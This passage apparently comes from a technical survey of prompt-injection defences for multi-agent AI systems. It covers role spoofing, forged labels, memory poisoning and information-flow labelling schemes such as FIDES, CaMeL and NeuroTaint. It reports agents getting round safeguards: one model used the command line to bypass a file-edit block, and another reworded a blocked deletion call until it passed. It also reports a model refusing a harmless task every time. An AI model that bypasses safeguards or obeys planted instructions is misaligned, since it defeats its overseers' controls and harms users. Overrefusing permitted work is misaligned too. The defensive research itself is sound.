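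Han's forged line is a claim of this kind, and Han cites role confusion as the likely cause. That connection is an inference, because Han's five models are not the ones that Ye and colleagues probed, but it fits the behavior of other models. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed and changing only how each instruction arrived. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the models followed a policy in the real system message less often than the same policy sent as a user message with a text label. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with its reasoning mode on or off. An attacker who can write labels could therefore give an instruction more weight than a genuine system message carries.

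The same study found that when two conflicting instructions shared one message, models usually followed the first. This should favor the scaffold, whose label comes before anything the attacker wrote, but that advantage evidently wasn't enough on Claude Code.

Training can reduce role confusion, but possibly only for the forgeries in the training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cues that models use to work out who is speaking: content (the style and sense of the text) and structure (the markers around it). Most chat formats have genuine markers that outside text can't contain, because the software converts any imitation into ordinary characters. A model that relied only on the genuine markers would always identify the speaker correctly. After Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading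 content, it still mistook most imitation markers for genuine ones. Training it against imitation markers instead did not make it more resistant to misleading content.

They also attacked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with text that imitated both cues at once. Using AgentDojo's office tasks, they compared how often a model carried out an attacker's task when the user asked for it and when the request was planted in a tool result. The rates were 28.6% and 29.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 49.8% and 47.8% for GPT-5.4, so both models followed the planted request about as often as the user's. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, at 34.8% and 22.0%. The attackers in these tests could insert any characters, and a tool that filtered its output would make the imitation harder.

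The scaffold records the true role of every message, so it can flag a mismatch when a probe shows that the model is treating part of a tool result as the user's words. Edelman and colleagues report nearly perfect separation of clean conversations from spoofed ones. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, got weaker results when they adapted Ye and colleagues' original probes to two open models. The probe ranked a successful attack above a harmless text 82% of the time on one model and 80% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. For failed attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. Probing requires access to the model's internal state, so a developer who rents a closed model can't add it. Probing also can't catch an injection that doesn't imitate another sender.

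### What the agent remembers

A label is only one of the things in the prompt that influence an agent, and the agent's notes from earlier sessions are another. Han planted in the target's memory a short record of an earlier request to use the same tool. In one version the agent had refused, and in the other it had complied and finished the job. Han tested these records on DeepSeek V4 Pro in four combinations of scaffold, label and attack, with 20 runs for each.

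The average breach rate was 40% without any record, 81.2% after a remembered success and 6.2% after a remembered failure. On Claude Code with the strong label and the forged line, a remembered refusal reduced the rate from 85% to 5%, a larger effect than any label had. A remembered success raised the rate from 10% to 80% on Claude Code with the strong label and no forgery, and from 10% to 50% on OpenClaw.

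When Han planted both records, the averages were 41.2% and 43.8%, depending on the order, close to the average with no memory. OpenClaw with the weak label was an exception, and its rate rose from 55% to 80% in one order and 90% in the other.

These records named the same tool and described the same request, so a model with a record of refusing could simply repeat the refusal. The experiment doesn't show that refusing one attack protects an agent from a different one. Han also chose the four combinations by their earlier breach rates, so some of the change in very high or low rates may be chance. Still, the result is worrying for repeated attacks, because a strong label will offer Mailer less protection if it has already complied with a hostile request and kept a note that all went well.

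### The cost on harmless requests

Mailer's job is to carry out another agent's instructions, so a warning against such instructions could also block its legitimate work. Under the strong label, the model is supposed to reply as it would to a colleague's request but not follow embedded instructions, so it must decide which requests are acceptable.

Han tested how the strong label affects harmless work by sending two tasks over A2A with and without it. One task was to summarize a public file and save the summary, and the other was to register a simple calculator as an MCP tool. On both OpenClaw and Claude Code, three models ran each task 20 times with the label and 20 times without it, for 480 runs in total. All 240 OpenClaw runs succeeded, though the label slowed the file task by 12 to 19 seconds. Claude Code's completion rates were as follows.

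| Model on Claude Code | File task, no label | File task, strong label | Calculator, no label | Calculator, strong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 95% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The failures had different causes. GLM-5.3 refused the calculator every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to register it but stopped when it hit Claude Code's block on editing sensitive files. MiniMax-M3 sometimes hit the same block and completed the task by using the command line to get around it, which is concerning.

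The calculator request resembles the attack, since both ask the target to register a new tool. On Claude Code, GLM-5.3 with the strong label refused both, so its perfect record against the attack partly reflects a refusal to register anything for another agent. On OpenClaw, the same model with almost the same label refused all 20 attacks that lacked the forged line and completed all 40 harmless tasks. The label can help a model distinguish attacks from harmless requests, but its effect depends on the surrounding prompt and permissions. A team adding such a label would need to test it on its own scaffold, with harmless requests as well as attacks.

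### Labels that permit sharing

Han's labels concern integrity, whereas Mahapatra (2026) studied confidentiality markers in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*. An agent read a customer record through MCP, then either sent a message to a remote agent over A2A or stopped. The record had a header marking it confidential and internal, a header marking it public and fine to share, or no header, and was otherwise identical. The agent's standing policy forbade sending confidential or sensitive content without authorization.

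Mahapatra wrote ten records and ran each version four times on each of four models. A trial counted as a leak if the outgoing message contained an exact copy of any of six values, such as the customer's name, phone number or account number. The table shows the number of leaks in 40 trials.

| Model | Confidential header | No header | Public header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |
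| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The public header increased sharing in three of the four models, and in Claude Sonnet 5 it did so for all ten records. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were the most affected, but in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5 usually sent no message unless the record had the public header, and every message it sent contained at least one of the values. GPT-5.6 Luna sent a message in at least 90% of trials under every header but copied values only from records marked public.

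The experiment can't show whether the confidential header prevents leaks. Three models leaked nothing even without a header, so it had nothing to prevent, and the fall from five leaks to one in Claude Sonnet 5 is too small to be conclusive. An earlier version of the study compared only confidential and public headers and found the same large gap for Claude Sonnet 5. The records without a header show that most of the gap came from the public header increasing sharing. Mahapatra's scoring also misses paraphrases, so a count of zero doesn't mean that no information leaked.

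Sharing a record marked public is reasonable if the mark is genuine. But the header was just the first line of the record, so anyone able to edit the record could have written it. Mahapatra didn't test forged headers. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026) tested a similar attack, in which retrieved documents contain text that imitates source information or disclosure rules but gives no direct command. Some models disclosed information they should have withheld. A filter that looks for commands can miss such text. The paper recommends that systems never let untrusted documents define their own controls. In the running example, the scaffold should use its own records to decide whether the contact list is secret, and ignore anything in the list or a supplier's message that contradicts them.

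## How labels are computed when agents combine, summarize and delegate

The conservative rule joins the labels of everything in a model's prompt, whether or not the model used it. If C is the set of items in the prompt and ℓ(c) is the label of item c, the output y receives the label

ℓ(y) = ⊔ { ℓ(c) : c ∈ C }.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a tool's result gets the join of the data's own label and the label of the prompt that led to the call. The prompt's label matters because an attacker might mislead the agent into opening the wrong file. The file's contents may be trustworthy, but the attacker influenced which file the agent opened.

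### The rule applied to each message

The labels T and U don't show which website a message drew on. A more informative integrity label is the set of origins that may have influenced the message. One set is at least as restricted as another if it contains it, and the join is the union:

{user, A} ⊔ {user, B} = {user, A, B}

A confidentiality label can likewise be the set of people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is the intersection of the two sets, because a combined text may go only to people who may read every part of it.

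In the supplier example, let A, B and C be the three suppliers' pages, with the planted instruction on page B. Reader requests all three pages in one turn. The table leaves out the developer's instructions, which everyone trusts, and includes the contact list as an origin like any other.

| Step | Message | What the scaffold joins | Origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's request to Planner | The request | {user} |
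| 2 | Planner's assignment to Reader | The request | {user} |
| 3 | Page B arrives at Reader | The page and Reader's call | {user, B} |
| 4 | Reader's report to Planner | The assignment and three pages | {user, A, B, C} |
| 5 | Planner's assignment to Mailer | The request and the report | {user, A, B, C} |
| 6 | Contact list arrives at Mailer | The list and Mailer's call | {user, A, B, C, contacts} |
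| 7 | Mailer's request to send an email | The assignment and the list | {user, A, B, C, contacts} |

If the policy trusts the user and distrusts websites, every message from step 3 onward is U. Messages 6 and 7 are also secret because of the contact list.

The legitimate email would have exactly the same label as the theft, because Mailer needs the contact list to find the colleague's address and the suppliers' prices to write the body.

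Labels also depend on the order of events. If Reader fetched the pages one after another, page B's label would include A, because page A could have influenced which address Reader opened next. If Planner gave Mailer the colleague's name at step 2, before any report came back, that message would have the label {user}. If Planner wrote the same message after step 4, its label would include all three suppliers.

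Sets of origins are also useful after an attack. Once someone discovers that page B was hostile, the scaffold can list every message with B in its label. With T and U, it could list the messages that drew on any website, but couldn't pick out the ones that drew on B.

### What a sub-agent inherits and returns

When Planner delegates a task, the sub-agent usually starts with a fresh prompt that contains little besides the assignment. It therefore inherits the assignment's label, which covers everything in Planner's prompt when Planner wrote the assignment, including text the sub-agent never receives. After step 4, Planner can't create a sub-agent with the label {user} by writing it a short, harmless-looking assignment, because even that assignment might be the attacker's idea.

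A sub-agent's result is labeled with the join of the labels on its assignment and on everything it read. Many scaffolds discard the sub-agent's working notes and pass only the final summary to the parent. This shortens the parent's prompt but doesn't lower the summary's label.

If Planner starts a separate Reader for each of the three suppliers at step 2, their reports have the labels {user, A}, {user, B} and {user, C}. The instruction on page B can't alter the price that another Reader copied from page A. The separation ends when Planner reads the three reports together, and the label on its next message includes all three suppliers. Ordinary code could instead extract the three prices and sort them without mixing their labels.

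A tool can also lose a label between agents. Zhong and colleagues give the example of one tool that is allowed to send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent could send a secret to its own user and then read it back without the label that marked it as secret. Mailer would have this problem if it could search its outbox, unless the scaffold stored each email's label and restored it when Mailer read the email.

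### Labels on an agent, a message or a field

The scaffold can keep one label per agent, per message or per field within a message. This choice affects how far a label spreads.

| Label attached to | Planner's assignment to Mailer | Planner's next, unrelated job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | {user, A, B, C} | Still includes A, B and C until a restart |
| Message | {user, A, B, C} | {user}, if the scaffold starts a new prompt |
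| Field | Recipient {user}, body {user, A, B, C} | {user}, if the scaffold starts a new prompt |

The simplest scheme puts a label on the agent. Like Biba's low-water mark, this label worsens with each untrusted item and doesn't recover. Labels on messages let the scaffold recompute the join from what is in the prompt. This helps little if the agent keeps its full transcript, because each new message will then carry every past origin under either scheme.

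Labels on fields can separate a trusted recipient from an untrusted body only if the scaffold fills in the recipient field. If Planner's model writes the whole assignment at once, every field gets the join of all the labels in the prompt, because page B could have influenced any field. The recipient in the table has the label {user} only if the scaffold copied it from the user's request.

Labeling fields separately is most useful when the data comes from a tool. In RTBAS, Zhong and colleagues let each region of a message have its own label, so a bank record can have a trusted date next to a description that a stranger wrote. Finer labels also give developers more chances to forget one. RTBAS treats unlabeled regions as public and trusted, so forgetting a label weakens the defense. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*,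 suggest the safer default of giving unlabeled documents the most restrictive label.

### Why matching text is unreliable

The conservative rule keeps many labels that don't matter. For example, page C stays in the label even if it didn't affect the output of Planner's model. A more precise rule could keep an origin only if its text reappears in the output, which software can check without a language model.

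In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a gate that stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text an agent has read and looks for them in later tool calls that cross a protected boundary. The gate separately checks whether anyone authorized the call.

In one test, a memory file contained a forged claim that the user had approved the permanent deletion of some emails. The gate blocked the agent's call to the deletion tool because the call's data matched a registered source. The agent then rewrote the parameters and tried again, and the second call went through. The tool was a dummy, so no emails were deleted. An agent may reword a call simply because the first version failed, so this failure can happen without a clever attacker.

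Text matching also blocks legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and in six of them the gate denied at least one call. Of the eight denials, five came from legitimate reuse of content, two came from misleading matches on file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks ultimately failed.

The gate had been scanning the descriptions that agents attach to their commands, which often repeat something the agent has just read. Restricting the scan to fields that transmit data removed four false denials. This solved only part of the problem, because agents often have to send text they have read. Mailer, for example, can't send a price comparison without the suppliers' prices.

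Better text matching cannot detect an influence that leaves no text behind. In one test case from *Ghost in the Agent*, a poisoned search result is disguised as a compliance notice that requires agents to submit their results to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent normally passes its results to a tool that runs code, but after reading the notice, it calls a tool that sends them out instead. The attacker influenced which tool the agent called, but the data in the call is the user's own research.

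The paper defines this kind of influence by a comparison. Let Π be the agent's actual run and Π′ the run with the suspect source replaced by neutral text. The source influenced call j, even without appearing in it, if

toolⱼ ∉ Π′ or argsⱼ(Π′) ≠ argsⱼ(Π).

Without the input, the call disappears or its arguments change. If page B lists prices that expire at noon, Planner may tell Mailer to send the comparison immediately. The email might not mention the deadline, but it wouldn't have gone out that morning without page B.

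More precise tracking therefore has to estimate which inputs the model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that separating the influence of different sources inside a model is an open research challenge. It also counts labels and the software that propagates them among the components that must work correctly for the defense to hold. A model that decides which labels to keep would become one of those components, unless the scaffold can make its mistakes harmless.

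### Permissive propagation

Siddiqui and colleagues propose keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Their method does not trust its own estimate of influence. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record its output y.
2. Pick a more permissive label L′ and remove every document whose label is not at or below L′.
3. Measure how likely the model would be to write y from the remaining documents. If the output is nearly as likely as before, try a still more permissive label.
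4. Run the model again with only the documents that the chosen label allows, and return this new output with the new label.

Formally, the more permissive label passes the test if

U(y | C) − U(y | C restricted to L′) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. The utility U is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how much a text surprises a model. For an output of n tokens with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, perplexity is (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). It equals 1 when the model is certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less expected.

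Suppose Planner has written the assignment to send out the contact list. The scaffold removes the supplier report and estimates how likely Planner would be to write the same assignment from the user's request alone. Planner would be very unlikely to do so, so the assignment stays U. If Planner had instead written a note confirming the colleague's name, the note would be just as likely without the report, and the scaffold could lower the note's label to T.

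Step 4 provides the security. If the test wrongly concludes that page B had no influence, the model writes its final output without page B in the prompt, so the planted instruction can't reach that output. The mistake can make the answer worse, but it can't make the label false. An attacker can still add distracting material that keeps the label from improving, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge.

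They tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, now an old model. The first test set has made-up personal records, with 14 documents for each question and a separate label for each document, which gives 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) possible combinations. The second has pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, and the third has 40 handwritten conversations with an agent that searches the web, email or a calendar.

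| Test set | Measure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records | Found exactly the right labels | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| News articles | Improved the label where possible | 56.7% | 39.3% |
| Agent conversations | Improved the label where possible | 85% | 95% |

As a baseline, Siddiqui and colleagues asked the model itself which documents had mattered. On the personal records, the smaller model was exactly right only 1.6% of the time and the larger 12.7%. In the agent conversations, asking the model improved the label in 45% and 80% of cases. The method therefore has some use when there are only two labels, but it lacks the protection of step 4.

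The agent results are the most relevant here, but the sample is very small. Only 20 of the 40 conversations allowed any improvement, so 85% is 17 of those 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. None of the three test sets contains planted instructions, so the security case depends on the argument about step 4, which is a good one, rather than on tests against attackers.

In the news results, the smaller model guessed wrong in 23% of the cases where it improved a label, dropping a source that the correct answer needed. The new output was still correctly labeled but could differ from the original.

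The extra computation depends on how detailed the labels are. The scaffold needs one comparison and perhaps one rerun if the only labels are T and U, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially if every page has its own label. Zhong and colleagues estimate 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. The sets of origins that made the worked example informative would therefore require many extra model calls with this method.

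### Screening the history before the model acts

RTBAS estimates relevance before the model writes anything. A screener marks the regions of the agent's history that seem relevant to the next step. The scaffold joins their labels and hides every region that is more restricted than the joined label. The model then chooses its next action based on what remains. If the action's policy doesn't permit the joined label, the scaffold asks the user.

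Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One prompts a second language model to pick out the relevant regions. The other runs a small open model over the text and measures its attention, roughly how strongly each output token draws on each input token. A small neural network then uses these measurements to classify each region as relevant or not. It was right 81% of the time on held-out examples from AgentDojo.

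RTBAS's security does not depend on the screener's accuracy, because it has the same protection as permissive propagation. If the screener wrongly marks page B as irrelevant and the joined label comes out as T, the scaffold hides page B before the model acts. If the screener wrongly marks page B as relevant, the label becomes U and the user may get an unnecessary question.

With two-level labels, however, Mailer sees either all untrusted text or none of it. If it needs the price from page A, the joined label is U, and all other U text stays visible, including the instruction on page B. The scaffold will still treat Mailer's next action as untrusted, but Mailer may well try to send the contact list. With sets of origins, a joined label of {user, A} would hide page B.

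On AgentDojo, RTBAS prevented every attack that violated its policies while completing about 2% fewer tasks. Zhong and colleagues also tested it on accidental leaks of private data. In all but one task, RTBAS matched an ideal screener in which tool calls it ran without asking the user.

### Removing a label but leaving the text

It takes less work to drop the label of an input that seems unused and leave the prompt and output unchanged. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, so a wrong guess about whether an input was used can remove a label that should have stayed.

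To see how much a less conservative rule could help, they first collected prompt templates from 2,103 families of open-source programs and filled them with plausible values. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so the conservative rule was right about most inputs in a single call. Its errors could accumulate in a chain of calls. If 87% of inputs mattered at each handoff, independently of the other handoffs, only 57% of the labels would still reflect a real influence after four handoffs.

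Sightline records how strongly each attention head in a model attends to each input. A simple classifier then learns which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. Xu and colleagues proved that small changes to an input can affect a transformer's output only through attention. They also proved that an input can affect the output even when attention to it is weak, so no threshold on attention alone can be completely safe.

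Removing an input to see what changes fails when the same content appears twice, because the model still has the other copy. Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a passage and tested how well this method distinguished the original from unrelated text. Its score fell from above 92 to between 54 and 69, on a scale where guessing gets 50. Sightline's score stayed at 99 or higher.

A self-replicating prompt produces duplicated text. If Planner's history contains one copy of the attack from the web page and another in Reader's report, a test that removes one copy at a time could miss the influence of both. Permissive propagation with T and U avoids this by removing all untrusted text together.

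Sightline isn't guaranteed to catch every real influence, so Xu and colleagues adjust its threshold on labeled examples to keep the average share it misses within a chosen limit. With a 1% limit, Sightline dropped 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. They also rebuilt the attention screener from RTBAS and trained it on their data, but it dropped only 15% to 29% at the same limit. Without the threshold adjustment, the screener found only 42% to 77% of the 476 cases in which an output copied a planted value word for word, while Sightline found all of them.

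Xu and colleagues then tried Sightline on a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo, with a looser limit of 5%. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy against untrusted actions still blocked all 34 tool calls made to carry out an attack. This is encouraging, but 34 calls are too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent. The 5% limit also assumes that new prompts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can look for text that influences the model while appearing unused, and the researchers didn't test Sightline against such an attacker.

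Sightline is fast, taking a fraction of a second for each call, and an open model can analyze a closed model's text with about the same accuracy. Sightline would make sense where a missed label is tolerable, such as deciding which messages a person should review first. For Mailer's send function, the methods that remove the text along with the label are safer.

### Reconstructing flows from logs

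NeuroTaint, presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (April 2026), analyzes the log after a run. It builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations, including ones from earlier sessions. It uses the graph to find the sources that could have reached each sink, then looks for evidence that they did.

The first checks compare content, starting with the cheapest:

1. When a source returns text, NeuroTaint adds a unique random code to it and later looks for this code in the sink's arguments.
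2. It looks for sequences of characters that the source and the arguments share.
3. It converts both texts into numerical representations of their meaning and measures how similar they are.
4. It repeats the comparison of meaning on small pieces of the source, since a planted paragraph can get lost in a long page.

If all four fail, NeuroTaint tries the counterfactual test. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as a notice that the search found nothing, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint counts that as evidence that the source influenced the call. The model predicts the answer without rerunning the agent, and it estimates its own confidence score. NeuroTaint replaces sources one at a time, so repeated copies of an attack could mislead it in the way described above.

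To evaluate NeuroTaint, its developers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. The source is supposed to influence the sink in half of the scenarios but not in the other half. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority result. They compared NeuroTaint with a system based on FIDES, Costa and colleagues' enforced-label system.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision P, the share of reported flows that are real, with recall R, the share of real flows that the system reports:

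F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, for an F1 of 0.928. The FIDES-style baseline had a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540, for an F1 of 0.522. The next table shows how many scenarios each system flagged in some of the main categories.

| Scenario type | Should it be flagged? | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | Yes | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
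| Meaning survives several rewrites | Yes | 35 of 42 | 31 of 42 |
| Influence on a decision | Yes | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Across sessions or agents | Yes | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Source and sink both present, no flow | No | 1 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| Same topic, no flow | No | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The row on sessions and agents is closest to the Reader, Planner and Mailer problem. The baseline lost the source when a session ended, while NeuroTaint saved its graph and reloaded it. The paper doesn't separate the session scenarios from the agent scenarios, so it's unclear how well NeuroTaint does on handoffs between agents alone.

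As the last row shows, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the output merely concerned the same topic. It could therefore produce many false alarms in ordinary use, for example when an agent comparing suppliers reads many pages on the same topic and then writes about it. A second model can help remove false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also 8 of the 187 real flows. However, its instructions explained how to treat the benchmark's test markers, and a reviewer in ordinary use wouldn't have that help.

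The comparison with FIDES is weaker evidence for NeuroTaint than the gap in F1 suggests. Flagging all 400 scenarios would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is better than the FIDES baseline. The baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a problem connecting it to those frameworks than a failure to follow labels. Without those four, its F1 would be about 0.58, and NeuroTaint would still be far ahead. A plain application of the conservative rule, with labels kept intact between sessions, would probably miss fewer real flows than this baseline but raise more false alarms.

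NeuroTaint's developers also designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow that their system detects. They fixed the correct answers before comparing the systems, and two of them reviewed every scenario, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. On two older benchmarks by other researchers, the systems scored almost the same, with F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 for both on a selection of cases from ToolEmu. Those benchmarks check whether an action was unsafe, not where its data came from, so they don't test NeuroTaint's main purpose.

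The recall figure also depends on the agent. TaintBench counts a scenario as a real flow if it was designed to produce one, even when the agent refuses to carry it out. With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, at least partly because that model ignored more of the attacks.

NeuroTaint doesn't block anything. In the supplier example, it would report the link from page B to the email after Mailer had sent the contact list. The report could still help someone find what else page B influenced, including notes that an agent saved and might use in a later session.

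## Rules that stop an action or message because of its label

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs continuously on its owner's computer, labels text from outside but doesn't enforce the labels. It puts the text between markers with a unique identifier and adds a security warning in front. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) inspected the source code as of April 27, 2026, and found that the markers reach only the model and that no software running after the model checks them. OpenClaw asks its owner to approve some shell commands, but it selects them based on the command, not on where the data in it came from.

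In a small test, Maloyan and Namiot gave a model OpenClaw's warning and a marked note about a stranger's email. The note contained the attacker's web address. The owner asked the model to set up the daily health check that the email had suggested. In 19 of 20 trials, the model wrote a valid request for a scheduled job that would report to that address. Maloyan and Namiot report no trials without the warning, so it's unclear whether the warning helped.

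A warning against planted instructions helps little here, because the owner did ask for the job and the attacker supplied only an address. Software that kept the email's label could have detected that the address came from an untrusted source and prompted the owner before scheduling anything.

### How FIDES checks a tool call

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, makes this kind of check before every tool call. It also hides untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. Otherwise that model's label would become U as soon as the agent opened a web page. A single FIDES agent could handle the supplier request like this:

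1. The user's request enters the message history with the label T.
2. The model asks for supplier B's page, and the tool returns it with the label U.
3. U is more restricted than the history's label, so FIDES stores the page in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the history. The history stays T.
4. The model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the price from the variable. FIDES stores the answer in a second variable, also labeled U.
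5. The model requests an email to the colleague and gives the second variable's name as the body. FIDES replaces the name with the stored text, which keeps its label.
6. A policy engine compares the labels on the request with the email tool's rule. The tool runs only if the request passes.

The planted instruction can still mislead the quarantined model, which might report a false price or return the attacker's text instead. But the instruction can't add a second email or change the recipient, because the model that makes those choices never reads the page.

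The quarantined model comes from Willison's Dual LLM pattern. Costa and colleagues changed the pattern so that it hides only data that would make the history's label more restrictive. A trusted date can therefore stay visible next to an untrusted description.

They give two basic policies. The strict rule for an action with consequences is

ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T,

where ℓ_call is the label on the decision to call the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on its arguments. The rule for sending data out is

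R ⊆ S,

where R is the set of people who will receive the data and S is the set of people who may read it. The strict rule would refuse the price comparison, because the body of the email is U. A developer can relax the rule so that only the decision and the recipient have to be T.

Some tasks require the model to act on what a page contains. For example, a user may want to place an order only if supplier B has stock. The model can open the hidden variable, but then its history becomes U and the strict rule blocks the order. It can instead ask the quarantined model for a yes or no. A policy may allow actions based on an untrusted yes or no because the answer carries only one bit. An attacker can make the answer false but can't use it to deliver an instruction.

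Costa and colleagues tested these designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that their policies allowed.

| Agent | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 |
| Agent that can't read hidden data | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

With the checks off, the model in FIDES could open a hidden variable and continue. The agent that couldn't read hidden data was safe without checks, but it could do fewer kinds of work. When there was no attack, FIDES with checks completed 50% of tasks, averaged over the four application areas. The ordinary agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without.

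The zeros depend on correct labels, which were easy to supply in this test because Costa and colleagues could mark a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. In a real deployment, someone has to work out in advance which fields a stranger could write to. The cases the researchers removed include attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions. Such attacks don't violate these policies, but a self-replicating prompt can spread by changing text alone.

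FIDES also deliberately leaves open the implicit flows that Denning described. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about the secrets it has read. Costa and colleagues say that preventing these leaks would essentially mean forbidding the agent to make any publicly visible change after reading a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that attackers can make such leaks efficient.

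### Whether FIDES leaves enforcement to the model

In the FIDES paper's algorithm, the loop around the model checks the policy after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs. The policy is ordinary code that compares labels, and the model can't skip it. If the policy returns false, the call doesn't happen. The test results fit this description, since the same agent let 21 attacks through with the checks off and none with them on. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the FIDES paper by stating that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement.

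The model decides when to open a hidden variable, which affects how often the policy blocks its later work. The quarantined model decides what to extract from untrusted text. Mistakes by either model can leave the user with a wrong answer or an unfinished task, but neither model decides whether the policy check runs.

Shim and colleagues argue that FIDES would be vulnerable to their attacks, which need no planted instruction. In one, an outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent writes someone's private health information there because the request looks like ordinary teamwork. They didn't run these attacks on FIDES, partly because it didn't fit their benchmark.

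If the health record lists its permitted readers and the outsider isn't one of them, the rule R ⊆ S blocks the write, however innocent the request looks. The write could go through if the scaffold labeled the outsider's request as trusted and enforced only the rule on consequential actions. This serious failure would come from a bad label and a missing rule, not from leaving the decision to the model.

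Shim and colleagues' defense, FlowSeal, also uses code outside the model to intercept every outgoing write. But if the recipient isn't already approved, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the private records and decides whether the text is safe to release. FlowSeal therefore relies on a model where FIDES compares labels. It still worked well in their tests, where at most 3.3% of private items leaked.

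### CaMeL plans before it reads

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. A CaMeL agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a Python program to carry out the request.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Tool results go into the program's variables, which the privileged model never sees.
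3. A quarantined model with no tools processes any text that needs reading, such as a page with a price on it.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the policy before each tool call.

Page B can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step to the program. For example, if the program has one step for a product that is in stock and another for one that is sold out, page B can affect which of the two runs.

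Narisetty and colleagues quote CaMeL's own results on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The model excludes injections that only make the agent produce misleading text, which may be why *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks.

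CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in when it decides what to do. FIDES chooses one step at a time, so it can respond to anything it is allowed to see. CaMeL's program needs steps written in advance for every possibility. If supplier B's prices have moved to another page and the program has no step for that case, it can't look for them.

### Sub-agents that keep their tools until they read untrusted data

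In both designs, the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes ELBA, a system in which a sub-agent starts with tools and loses access to some only when it reads something untrusted.

An ELBA agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have, such as reading a file or sending a message. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it uses an effect outside the agent's permissions. An agent can only start sub-agents with the same permissions or fewer. For labels, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library, LIO, which keeps a current label for each computation, updates the label whenever the computation reads something, and checks it before each action.

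If Planner started Reader in this way, Reader could look up the supplier list or post a status update before opening page B. Opening the page would make Reader's label untrusted, and the library would then block any action that required trusted data. Planner would receive Reader's result sealed. It could pass the result to a tool without opening it, and Planner's label would stay trusted.

This is Biba's low-water mark applied to one sub-agent at a time. The restriction ends when the sub-agent finishes, so it doesn't affect Planner unless Planner opens the result.

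The researchers tested ELBA on AgentDojo's messaging tasks with four models. All four resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies switched off, so this first test could not measure enforcement. The researchers then simulated a worst case by replacing a sub-agent's whole prompt with its input whenever that input contained an injection, so that the sub-agent received the attacker's text as its task. Each figure in the table is out of 735 runs.

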